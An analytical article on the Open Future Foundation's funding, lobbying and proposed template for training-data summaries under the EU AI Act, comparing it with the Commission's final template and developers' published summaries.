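# Open Future Foundation and training-data transparency in the EU AI Act

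## Open Future, its funders and the law it set out to shape

Open Future is a small think tank that tries to influence European Union policy on copyright, digital infrastructure and artificial intelligence. It is a non-profit foundation under Dutch law, run by Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The legislators left open how much the summary must reveal, and in June 2024 Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, proposed a form for it. Open Future has also pressed for lighter rules for open-source AI and for public investment in AI.

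### People and affiliations

Open Future launched publicly on 5 March 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2021* (2022). Keller, its policy director, is a political scientist. His Social Europe author profile, *Paul Keller*, lists ten years as co-director of the Amsterdam think tank Kennisland, a research fellowship at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, and a seat from 2013 to 2018 on the board of Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open copyright licences. He and Tarkowski form the executive board. The supervisory board that oversees them consists of Martin Senftleben, its chair, and Renata Avila, according to Open Future's *Transparency* page.

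Open Future's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) records that Zuzanna Warso joined as director of research in June 2022. She is one of the group's three co-directors but does not sit on the executive board. The staff grew from four people in 2023 to five in 2024 and six in 2025. All of them work from home.

The field is small, and the same names recur. Open Future is a member of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 45 organisations that defend civil liberties online, and of COMMUNIA, a Brussels-based association that campaigns for a larger public domain. Keller is COMMUNIA's president. In July 2022 COMMUNIA won an eight-year grant from the Arcadia Fund, a charitable foundation that was also Open Future's main funder at the time. Open Future described its role in securing the grant as "instrumental". The two groups worked together on the AI Act's copyright provisions in 2023, so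 their agreement on the subject should count as roughly one opinion. Senftleben co-wrote a study of copyleft licensing and generative AI that Open Future commissioned and published in June 2024.

### What the lobbying register records

Organisations that want to influence EU decisions sign up to the EU Transparency Register, a public database meant to show which interests are represented in Brussels, on whose behalf and with what resources. It lists over 17,000 organisations. Its current rules come from an agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission that took effect on 1 July 2021, according to the register's *Guidelines*. In *Who really has the EU's ear*, Kergueno (2026) pointed out one large gap, which is that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) may still meet unregistered lobbyists.

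A second gap, which affects Open Future directly, is that organisations declaring themselves non-commercial have not had to state a lobbying budget since 20 September 2021. LobbyFacts' *Stichting Open Future*, a copy of the register entry as it stood on 19 April 2024, therefore gives a total budget for 2022 (€422,973) but not the amount spent on lobbying. The group first registered on 3 March 2021, two days before its launch. Of the five people listed in the entry, two spent half their time on lobbying, two a quarter and one a tenth, which adds up to 1.6 full-time posts. One person, Keller, held a pass to the Parliament. The entry lists the AI Act and its implementation first among the files the group was targeting, and the Act's interaction with the 2019 Copyright Directive second.

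Those staffing figures allow a crude estimate of the missing number. Open Future spent about €345,000 on personnel in 2023, when it had four staff, so 1.6 posts would have cost about €140,000 a year. The true figure could be quite different, because some staff may have worked part time. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) puts the digital industry's declared lobbying spending at €151 million, based on a count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Open Future's total spending on all activities in 2025 was 0.4 per cent of that.

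The April 2024 entry also shows no high-level meetings with the Commission, but Open Future had other contact with it. In June 2023 Open Future brought officials from the Commission's copyright unit together with rightsholders and AI developers at a seminar in Brussels, according to its *2023 annual report* (2024), and it reported working closely with the Commission's AI Office the following year. In September 2024 it joined the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps AI developers show that they comply with the Act. On 26 February 2025 it discussed the second draft with Professor Peukert, who co-chaired the work on the code's copyright chapter, according to the *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* published by his university, Goethe University Frankfurt. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Getty Images and the German press agency dpa also met him about that draft,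 and OpenAI and dpa each met him again about the third.

Contact with MEPs is harder to trace. In 2022 the group lobbied members directly on another law, the Data Act, but failed to get its proposal into Parliament's position. That November its policy analyst, Francesco Vogelezang, left to advise the Greens in the Parliament. Voss (2025), a draft Parliament report on copyright and generative AI by the German MEP Axel Voss, has an annex naming well over a hundred organisations and people who gave him input. Open Future is notably absent, although the list includes Google, Meta, Anthropic, many publishers' and authors' associations, and Liccium, a company that works with Open Future on a copyright registry.

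### Who pays

Open Future's spending rose every year, from €422,973 in 2022 to €451,117 in 2023, about €572,000 in 2024 and €622,158 in 2025. The group budgeted €730,000 for 2026 and had secured €544,000 of that when the year began, according to its *annual report 2025* (2026). Arcadia supplied about 70 per cent of the money in the first two years and 44 per cent in 2024, after which its grant ended.

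The table lists the funders named on the group's transparency page and those named only in its annual reports. "Core costs" means general funding, which could pay for work on any subject, including the AI Act.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Stated purpose | AI Act work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia | 2020–2024 | €1.05 million | Support under its open access programme | Core costs |
| Open Society Foundations | 2021–2022 | €210,000 | Support from its Information Programme | Core costs |
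| Open Society Foundations | 2023–2026 | $300,000 | General support | Core costs |
| EU, Horizon Europe programme | Awarded 2023 | €450,000 | NGI Commons, a project on EU policy for shared digital resources | No |
| EU | 2024 | €228,124 | CommonsDB, a registry of public-domain and openly licensed works | No |
| AI Collaborative | 2025 | €480,000 | How public and private investment shapes AI in the EU | No |
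| Stichting Internet Archive | 2025 | €95,000 | The 2026 review of EU copyright law | No |
| European AI & Society Fund | 2025 | €41,375 | Implementing the AI Act's copyright provisions | Yes |
| Mozilla Foundation | 2024 | $50,000 | Implementing the AI Act's training-data transparency rules | Yes |
| OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, GitHub, AWS | 2024 | €45,000 in total | Workshops on opt-outs from AI training | Yes |
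| Bertelsmann Stiftung | 2024–2025 | €35,000 | White paper on public AI | No |
| Wikimedia Switzerland | 2025 | €34,400 | Public AI | No |
| Omidyar Network | 2023 | $30,000 | Public digital infrastructure | No |
| NORAD (Norway's aid agency) | 2023 | $25,000 | Data governance for the Open Earth Platform Initiative | No |
| New America | 2023 | $15,000 | Meeting on internet protocols and standards | No |
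| SPARC | 2024 | €11,000 | Workshop on knowledge sharing | No |
| Open Source Initiative | 2024 | $10,000 | White paper on data governance in open-source AI | No |
| Internet Archive | 2023 | €10,000 | None stated | Unclear |
| Green Screen catalyst funds | 2024 | €4,500 | Reports and workshops | No |

The group's documents contain two small discrepancies. The 2025 annual report gives a different amount, €46,375, for the grant from the European AI & Society Fund, a pool of 17 funding partners. It also lists the Internet Archive money as support for public AI, while the transparency page lists it as support for the copyright review. The lobbying register's entry for 2022 includes a further €40,000 contribution from the Open Library of Richmond, with no stated purpose.

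Money earmarked for work on the AI Act came to roughly €135,000 over 2024 and 2025, about 11 per cent of what the group spent in those two years. None of the grants it reported for 2023, when Parliament and the member states negotiated the Act, was for that work, so its lobbying that year must have drawn largely on general support from Arcadia and the Open Society Foundations.

Mozilla gave Open Future $50,000 in 2024, around 8 per cent of that year's budget, for work on the training-data rules. The two organisations then wrote the June 2024 paper on the training-data summary together, and in November they held an event on it in Brussels. Mozilla is named on the paper, and Open Future lists the sum on its website. This openness makes Mozilla's role easier to assess than that of a funder that stays in the background. Still, the paper is not the work of a think tank independent of Mozilla,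 and an official who heard the same proposal from both organisations did not hear it from two independent sources.

Open Future's *annual report 2024* (2025) itemises the €45,000 from AI companies, but the list of funders on its website omits it. The money went towards the costs of closed workshops on how AI developers should respect opt-outs, which the companies attended with representatives of rightsholders, suppliers of opt-out tools and public-interest groups. The discussions fed into a policy brief of June 2024, and Open Future says the Commission later used elements of the brief in the Code of Practice. Companies bound by the rules therefore helped pay for a discussion of what compliance should involve. However, rightsholders also took part, the sum was modest and split among six companies, and in the same months Open Future was demanding more disclosure from those companies than the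 law clearly required. Open Future should still list the money on its website.

EU money raises a different difficulty. Open Future received no EU grants in 2023, but in 2025 the two EU projects brought in €285,061, or 45 per cent of its income. The Commission is behind both projects, and its AI Office wrote the official template for training-data summaries. Neither grant covers work on the AI Act, and there is little sign that the money has made the group timid. In 2025 it published an article in EUobserver against "gutting AI transparency" in the name of deregulation. The conflict is closer in NGI Commons, where the EU pays Open Future to draft strategy on how the EU should support digital commons. The resulting agenda includes a call for more EU spending in the field where Open Future itself works. When it won the grant, Open Future wrote that its role would give it "a favourable position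 to strengthen European policies" on such investment. This conflict matters when reading its budget proposals, but much less when reading its work on training data.

### The duties in Article 53

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Earlier drafts of the Act used the term "foundation model". The provider is the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. The Code of Practice covers this duty. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

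The opt-out comes from the 2019 Copyright Directive. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large quantities of material, unless the rightsholder has reserved this use under Article 4(3). For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Scientific research organisations have a separate exception that rightsholders cannot opt out of. In practice, the opt-out needs a signal that every crawler can interpret. In April 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, made Keller an editor of its draft vocabulary for such signals.

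An opt-out does little for a publisher who cannot find out whether a provider trained on its articles anyway. The summary is meant to help with this, and the dispute over it concerns a few words in recital 107, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation of the Act's articles. The summary should be "generally comprehensive" in scope instead of "technically detailed", so that parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, can exercise and enforce their rights. The recital's examples of what to include are a list of the main datasets and a narrative account of other sources. Under the recital, the AI Office should also take account of trade secrets. This wording does not require a catalogue of every work, but it leaves unclear whether, for example, a provider must identify the websites it scraped.

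The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no such duty. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, organisations of authors, performers and publishers demanded to know what AI companies had copied. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position that required providers of generative foundation models to publish a summary of the copyrighted data they used for training. In the final text, negotiators extended the summary to all content used for training. Providers therefore did not have to separate protected from unprotected material, and the summary could also serve people interested in the data for reasons other than copyright.

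Many rightsholders thought the result too weak. Voss, who had steered the 2019 directive through Parliament, called the summary wholly inadequate for copyright purposes because no summary can make clear which works a developer used. He wanted a full list of protected content, if necessary held by a trusted intermediary such as the EU's intellectual property office. He also denied that the legislators of 2019 had meant the mining exception to permit mass use of protected works by generative AI. Bird & Bird's *MEPs attempt to strike a new balance between AI and copyright* summarises a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee that also found a mismatch between the exception and the way developers train models. On 10 March 2026, Parliament adopted a resolution on the subject, with Voss as rapporteur.

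Open Future, by contrast, considers the 2019 exception an imperfect but sound compromise. It wants to keep the exception because the same rules that let companies train models also protect researchers and others who analyse what they can lawfully read. The group, which is devoted to open access, lobbies for disclosure because it reasoned that it could defend the exception only if opt-outs and training-data transparency worked in practice.

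## The form Open Future proposed for the training-data summary

Open Future wanted the summary to do more than help copyright holders check whether providers had respected their opt-outs. *Sufficiently detailed?* (June 2024) argued that the summary was also intended under the AI Act to serve people with different concerns, and it included a blueprint, a model form for the AI Office to adopt. Warso was the lead author, writing with Keller and with Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation.

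### Whose rights the summary serves

The brief's argument starts from the phrase "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" in recital 107. The word "including" implies that other parties have legitimate interests too, and much of the brief is an attempt to identify them.

Copyright holders need to check that a provider had lawful access to their works and respected any opt-out. People whose personal data a provider has collected can demand access, correction or deletion, but only if they know the provider has it. Warso and colleagues argued that this knowledge matters even when a model never repeats the data, because the European Court of Human Rights treats the mere storage of information about someone's private life as an interference with privacy. Researchers need to know what went into a model to explain its behaviour or replicate a result. Victims of discrimination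 may need evidence of where a bias came from. Small developers could learn where to find good data, and consumer groups could warn people about the limitations of products, including those that children use.

The recital's wording supports the general claim, but it supports some items on the list better than others. It refers to enforcing *rights*, and an interest in knowing something is not always a right. Data protection is the clearest case after copyright, because EU law gives individuals specific claims against the company that holds their data. The case for research is weaker. As the brief acknowledges, the right to science places obligations on states and does not require companies to share training data. The case for competition is the weakest, since a start-up has no general right under EU law to learn where a rival found its material. Discrimination and consumer protection fall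 in between. The law gives victims and consumers enforceable rights, but a summary of a model's training data would rarely settle an individual complaint.

Parts of the industry saw the duty as a copyright measure. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, described it during the negotiations as support for copyright enforcement and called it "of doubtful usefulness" even for that. Bitkom was commenting on Parliament's draft, before negotiators extended the duty to all training content. Open Future's *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* (2024) calls the extended duty "a broader transparency obligation". But the extension also made the summary easier for providers to write, which weakens it as evidence of a broader purpose. The European AI Office agreed with Open Future on at least one point. Its *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a set of slides from January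 2025, lists both data subjects and rightsholders as people the summary should help.

### What the blueprint asks for

Warso, Gahntz and Keller's *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024, v2.0) appeared on 19 September 2024, the day after the AI Office's public consultation closed. Open Future promoted this version from then on.

The form begins with the total number of works, datasets, gigabytes and tokens (the fragments into which a model splits text) in the training data, and an account of how the provider split the text into tokens. Researchers could use the totals to study how the quantity of data affects a model's behaviour, and the account of tokenisation to look for bias between languages, but none of this would help an individual author much.

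The blueprint then lists every dataset, with its name, a link, its owner or compiler, its type, its languages, its purpose, its size and its share of the total. An author could spot a dataset such as Books3, a collection of pirated books. A researcher who knew that a dataset contained abusive material could see how much of the training data it made up. The blueprint goes further than the recital, which suggests listing only the "main" data collections. Including smaller datasets is useful because one that is tiny compared with a web crawl can still contain thousands of books.

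For each dataset, the provider would also say where the material came from. If it came from users, the provider would name the products involved, so that people could find out whether their emails or posts might have been used for training. For licensed material, the summary would state the source and whether the deal was exclusive, which would interest competitors looking for data to license. Date ranges would help a publisher work out whether a provider collected its articles before or after the publisher opted out. The provider would also describe how it complied with copyright law and, where relevant, its legal basis for processing personal data.

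For scraped material, the blueprint asks for the names of the crawlers, the method for choosing links and a weighted list of the top 5 per cent or 100,000 internet domains for each modality, such as text or images. The list is the most useful item for publishers, who could check it for their own sites. Yacine Jernite, who advised on the blueprint, defends the idea in Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* with figures from FineWeb, a public dataset drawn from 4 million domains. The top 100 domains account for 5 per cent of its pages, the top 1,000 for 13 per cent and the top 10,000 for 28 per cent. A developer can therefore produce an informative list with little effort and leave outsiders to investigate the sites.

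In FineWeb, 5 per cent would be 200,000 domains, twice the blueprint's other figure. The blueprint does not specify which figure applies or how to weight the domains. Either way, the list would omit at least 3.8 million domains, and many photographers, bloggers and small publishers could not tell from it whether their sites were used.

On diversity, providers would describe what they did to make the data representative and, "where feasible", estimate the proportions of different languages, regions and other characteristics. Anti-discrimination groups could see which populations were missing, and a public body planning to use the model could focus its tests on those populations. The qualification "where feasible" is sensible because nobody can reliably estimate the demographics of billions of web pages, but it also makes it easy for a reluctant provider to skip the estimates.

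The last part, on processing, covers how the provider filtered, cleaned, anonymised, sampled and labelled the data, and how it recruited any crowdworkers. Privacy groups could learn whether the provider removed personal data and how long it kept the rest. Researchers could see what it filtered out as harmful. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), which Warso wrote with Gahntz, argues that a list of sources is not enough because processing can materially change what ends up in the training data.

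That is a good argument for a plain account of what the provider removed, but a weaker one for the numerical cut-offs that the blueprint also mentions. The recital calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" *instead of* technically detailed, whereas the June brief says that it should not be "overly technical". The brief puts that phrase in quotation marks, but it does not come from the recital and allows much more detail. Under the Act, the AI Office can also request information about training methods from providers through a separate, confidential channel.

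The September version resulted from written feedback and a workshop with experts from industry, academia and civil society. Warso, Keller and Gahntz wrote in *Sufficiently detailed summary* (2024) that they wanted to make the form clearer and workable in practice.

| Subject | June 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Described for the training data as a whole | Described for each dataset, including the parts of composite datasets |
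| Ethical review | Whether one took place, who did it and the outcome | No question |
| Crawlers | Method | Method and crawler names |
| Licensed copyright works | Part of a general category for third-party data | A category of their own |
| Synthetic data | Part of a general category for data the provider generated | A category of its own, with dates |
| Diversity | Proportions of relevant categories | Estimates, where feasible |
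| Legal basis | For all data collection and processing | For personal data only |

The change to sources matters most. Under the June form, a provider could have named a composite dataset in one place and given an unsorted list of origins in another, leaving readers unable to match them. The announcement of the new version gives no reason for dropping the question on ethical review. That question was an odd fit because it concerned the provider's conduct more than the content of the data.

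### The trade-secrets dispute

The main opponent was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include some of the largest AI developers. In a position paper that Open Future quoted in December 2024, CCIA said that providers' trade secrets must be safeguarded "at all costs" and that the exact content used to train a model was very sensitive.

Its other documents are more measured. CCIA's *Designing the AI Act Code of Practice* (2024) introduced a study that the association had commissioned from two lawyers. That study, Padova and Thess's *The AIA Code of Practice* (2024), recommended protecting trade secrets and taking "utmost account" of providers' knowledge when deciding how detailed their obligations under the code should be. In January 2025 the association published a rival form, described in CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025). Companies would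 disclose the types and main sources of their data and explain how they selected the data and used it in training. But the form's first principle is that transparency may not compromise trade secrets or confidential business information, which in practice would let a provider withhold almost anything it considered sensitive.

The industry's case for secrecy is strongest for dataset shares. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive covers information that is not generally known "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a provider could train only on public datasets and still have a secret mixture. The mixture can also be valuable. Figures OpenAI published in 2020 show that filtered web pages made up about four-fifths of the text available for training GPT-3 but only 60 per cent of the text used, because OpenAI gave extra weight to sources it considered better. Without such disclosure,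 a rival would have to find these ratios through expensive experiments. Law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), on a similar American law, says that for many companies the selection and composition of datasets are part of the "secret recipe" of their models.

Publication would also be irreversible, and it would give the information to competitors everywhere, including those that sell nothing in the EU. Most of the people the summary is meant to help do not need the percentages. A newspaper, for example, wants to know whether a provider took its articles, and it gains little from learning that news made up 4 per cent of the total. The European AI Office reported that providers in its 2024 consultation opposed disclosing precise percentages, individual works and web addresses, and specific data-processing methods.

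Open Future and Mozilla answered with a two-step test for providers to apply separately to each category of information. Providers would first ask whether the information is a trade secret at all. Under Article 2(1) of the directive, it must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Open Future conceded that providers work hard to keep their training data confidential. But it said that data from public websites and repositories is arguably not secret, that nobody could rebuild a dataset from a summary, and that a competitor would gain little from, say, a description of anonymisation techniques.

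This reply works better for some items than others. A web page may be public even if a provider has not disclosed training on it. Open Future's argument about commercial value is also hard to reconcile with the June brief, in which Warso and colleagues called secrecy about training data a potentially "significant competitive advantage" and wanted disclosure partly to help start-ups find good sources. Information that helps a start-up catch up with its rivals has commercial value almost by definition, so the competition argument for disclosure is strongest where the provider's trade-secret claim is also strongest.

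If the information does qualify as a trade secret, the remaining question is whether a public interest outweighs the secrecy. Open Future relied on Article 1(2)(b), under which the directive does not affect EU or national rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. Legislators can therefore order such disclosure, so trade secrets are not protected "at all costs". But the article only preserves disclosure duties found in other laws, so it does not show that legislators ordered disclosure here. The relevant law is the AI Act, and according to its recital, the AI Office should take "due account" of trade secrets. This leaves open the original question of how much detail is sufficient.

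The right level of detail probably differs by item. The names of public datasets and scraped domains are very useful to rightsholders and less so to competitors, who crawl much of the same web. Exact shares and filtering thresholds are more useful to competitors, and the blueprint would have lost little by asking for shares in broad bands. Some advocates of fuller disclosure draw a similar line. Hanna Möllers, a lawyer for the German journalists' union DJV, argued for disclosure by telling the European Federation of Journalists that "only the recipe, not the ingredients" can be a trade secret. But a summary that lists the ingredients with exact percentages comes close to giving the recipe.

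### The Brussels panel and the demand for every work

The two sides met in public on 20 November 2024, when Open Future and Mozilla held a panel in Brussels before more than 70 policymakers, industry representatives and campaigners. According to Open Future's (2024) summary, Sabrina Küspert of the AI Office wanted a template that balanced the different interests and that providers could implement. Ania Helseth of Meta stressed that AI development depends on large amounts of publicly available data, and said companies needed trade-secret protection while meeting the Act's transparency goals. Abbas Lightwalla of IFPI, which represents the record industry, said confidentiality should not be an obstacle and pointed out that many developers already disclose their training data. His example shows that disclosure is feasible, but it is weaker evidence of how much disclosure would harm a company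 like Meta, because the developers who disclose voluntarily may be those with the least to lose.

Lightwalla's position was close to that of his hosts, but many rightsholders wanted much more than the blueprint offered. The European AI Office, which had received about 430 responses to its consultation, reported that rightsholders and non-governmental organisations demanded "work-by-work disclosure" of everything used to train and test a model. Its slides group the two together, so they do not show how many of the NGOs agreed. Open Future did not ask for work-by-work disclosure and maintained that the Act requires a summary of the data, not the data itself. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *How to train your GPAI model*, likewise reads the recital as not requiring providers to specify each copyrighted work.

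There is also a practical objection. In *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, Quintais (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam who also commented on the blueprint, considers it impossible to itemise all the copyrighted material in a training set. According to a summary by the research programme AlgoSoc, almost any text or picture is original enough to qualify for copyright, the law varies from country to country, and records of who owns what are poor. These are good reasons not to demand a list of copyrighted works, but a provider could still list every web address it scraped without deciding who owned anything.

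The rightsholders had noticed a weakness in the proposal. Warso and colleagues wrote that creators need transparency to determine whether a model's training data includes their works, but a list of datasets and leading domains is often not enough to determine this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that many such proposals likewise don't call for the disclosures needed to reach their stated goal. A confidential search service could have helped by letting authors check for their own works without showing competitors the full list. Neither version of the blueprint asks providers for such a service, although the June brief cites searchable indexes that researchers had built over large training datasets as evidence that people could enforce their data-protection rights.

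## What the AI Office adopted and what developers have published

The Commission published the official template for the training-data summary on 24 July 2025. It resembles Open Future's blueprint in structure but requires much less detail. No large developer had published a summary by January 2026, but most have since. In August 2026, researchers could not find any developer that had listed the websites it scraped.

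### From outline to template

On 17 January 2025, the AI Office presented an outline to the copyright working group that was helping to draft the Code of Practice. According to its slides, which Open Future posted online, the office wanted providers to disclose "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". Group members had two weeks to comment.

Open Future and Mozilla replied on 29 January. Their main objection, set out in Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), was that providers would have to name only datasets making up more than 5 per cent of the data in their category. They wanted a list of every dataset. Otherwise, a provider could split Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, by language or domain ending into pieces small enough to go unnamed. With a single threshold, text would also be under-reported because it takes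 up much less space than video.

The AI Office took account of comments from 111 stakeholders, including providers, rightsholders, academics and public authorities. It had planned to finish by the end of June, but the final text appeared nine days before the duty took effect. The table compares the outline with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The middle column combines the January feedback with the blueprint.

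| Subject | Outline, January 2025 | Open Future's request | Final template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets to name | Those above 5% of the category | All | Those above 3% of public data in the same modality |
| Splitting datasets | No rule | A full list, to prevent evasion | Providers must measure each dataset whole |
| Size | Counts of tokens, images or minutes | Tokens and gigabytes for each dataset | One of three broad ranges per modality |
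| Licensed data | Total size per modality | Source, and whether the deal was exclusive | Yes or no, and the modalities |
| Scraped domains | Top 10% for each modality | Top 5% or 100,000 for each modality, weighted | Top 10% by size, "in a representative manner" across modalities |
| Processing | Removal of "unwanted" content | Details of filtering, anonymisation, sampling and labelling | General description of how the provider removed illegal content |

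On public datasets, the final text moved closer to Open Future's position. The threshold is lower, it applies to each modality separately, and the template forbids splitting a dataset "to prevent reporting circumvention". But 3 per cent can still be a lot of material. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed, equivalent to about three million books of 100,000 tokens each, and describe it only in general terms.

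The final template is further from Open Future's position on reporting the size of training data than the outline was. Under the outline, developers would have reported the size of each category of source, so readers could have worked out how much of a model's text came from scraping and how much from licences or users. The final template requires only totals, and its middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

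The change from "unwanted" to illegal content addressed Open Future's complaint that "unwanted" left providers to decide what to report, since EU law defines the new category. But providers no longer have to describe what else they filtered out. The template also has no question about anonymisation. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso warned that a company could comply by writing that it used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". Orr (2026) criticises the European and Californian laws more broadly in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, arguing that summaries of a dataset's composition leave the practices and reasoning behind it hidden.

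The Commission said it had to balance the fundamental rights of everyone concerned, and that it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. It asked for the most detail on public datasets because their contents are already public. In its view, a list of individual works would go beyond a "summary". It did not ask for the exact mix of sources, in order to protect how providers select data and train their models.

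This reasoning is fairly convincing for the mix but weaker for licensed data. The Commission argued that licensed data needs little disclosure because the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. That is true of a publisher that signed a deal, but a journalist or illustrator may not know that a publisher or collecting society has licensed their work.

### The list of scraped websites

The outline clearly asked for a separate list of domains for each modality. The final template instead asks for the top 10 per cent of all domains by size of content, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". Warso objected that a provider could read this as allowing a single combined list. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* also reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope.

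For example, suppose a provider scrapes 900 text domains with 1 GB of content each and 100 video domains with 100 GB each. A single list of the top 10 per cent by size would name all 100 video sites and no text sites. Separate lists for text and video would also name 100 sites in total, but 90 would be text sites and 10 would be video sites. Text publishers would therefore gain from separate lists, while most of the video sites would no longer be named.

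A list with no text sites is hardly representative, so using a single list is probably a misreading of the template. But the template does not define "representative", and the Commission did not explain why it dropped the clearer wording.

For a large crawl, the official rule can require a longer list than the blueprint's, although Warso presented it as a weaker version. A developer using FineWeb, the public dataset of 4 million domains, would have to list 400,000 domains under the 10 per cent rule, four times the blueprint's 100,000. Small and medium-sized companies must list only 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The outline had excluded small companies from this concession if their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, but the final template does not.

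The list also covers only what a provider scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. A provider that downloads Common Crawl reports it as a public dataset and does not have to list any of the domains in it. A publisher could look for its own pages there, but it would need to know which of Common Crawl's regular snapshots the provider used.

The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped and used content from a domain missing from the list, but this is voluntary. Such disclosure comes close to the search service that the blueprint lacked, and it could help small publishers more than a longer list would.

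### How much influence Open Future had

Warso wrote in July 2025 that the group's influence was visible in the interests the summary serves, its coverage of all stages of training and its categories of data sources. The similarities are real, but they don't prove that Open Future caused them.

The Commission's notice most closely matches Open Future's proposals in its list of interests. It includes the same interests, from copyright to competition, that Open Future and Mozilla had identified in June 2024. The January outline gave only rightsholders and data subjects as examples, so the longer list appeared after Open Future had pressed the point again. But other civil society groups and academics commented in the same period, and the notice bases several of the interests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Commission could have drawn on without Open Future's prompting.

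The other two similarities are weaker evidence. Recital 107 already mentions both pre-training and training, and many people designing such a form would have divided the data into public, licensed, scraped, user and synthetic.

Open Future's best evidence of influence is the ban on splitting datasets, which Warso's July article does not mention. The outline had no such ban, Open Future and Mozilla described the loophole, and the final template closed it. But others may have noticed the same weakness. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) note in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the last stage of drafting took place in private. Open Future probably had some effect on the ban, but nobody can tell how much without seeing the other comments.

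### What developers have published

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, and Warso feared that companies would present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

In December 2025, Warso and Keller looked for summaries of three new model families: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3 series. They found only short passages in the models' technical documentation. OpenAI's was a single sentence mentioning public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice.

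Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) offers two explanations. The companies may have been delaying until the AI Office could enforce the rules, or they may have wanted to hide that they all train on essentially the same public data. The first explanation fits what happened later. The second is plausible but hard to test without lists of domains. Warso and Keller also conceded that individuals might not be able to learn, even from properly completed summaries, whether a model was trained on their data.

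By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found five documents to assess, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each on up to 242 weighted metrics, such as whether the provider had given its name or identified its crawlers. One group measured transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and the other measured usefulness (whether people could find and understand it).

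The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Summaries from Hugging Face, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the Israeli company Bria AI also scored well. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33 per cent for transparency and 25 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft replied to a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

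Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) concluded in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that only the Phi summary failed and that well-funded companies could manage what small teams had done. The Apertus result supports the second conclusion, at least for developers willing to be open. The verdict on Microsoft needs some qualification, because Microsoft had not labelled the file as its official summary and, having released Phi-4 in December 2024, did not have to publish one until 2027.

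The study is also not independent of the campaign for the blueprint. Gahntz co-wrote the blueprint, and Mozilla funded the research, as ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* shows. The researchers chose the weights and counted the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a provider could lose marks for omitting something the law does not require. These choices could affect a borderline grade, but they hardly explain Phi-4's score of 4 per cent for the transparency of its section on public data sources.

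The large developers began to publish summaries as enforcement approached. Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by 7 August 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so publishers could not check the archive for their sites either. Some wording was evasive, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

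By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and the group had graded 64 of them. The table shows its results for ten large companies.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
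| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
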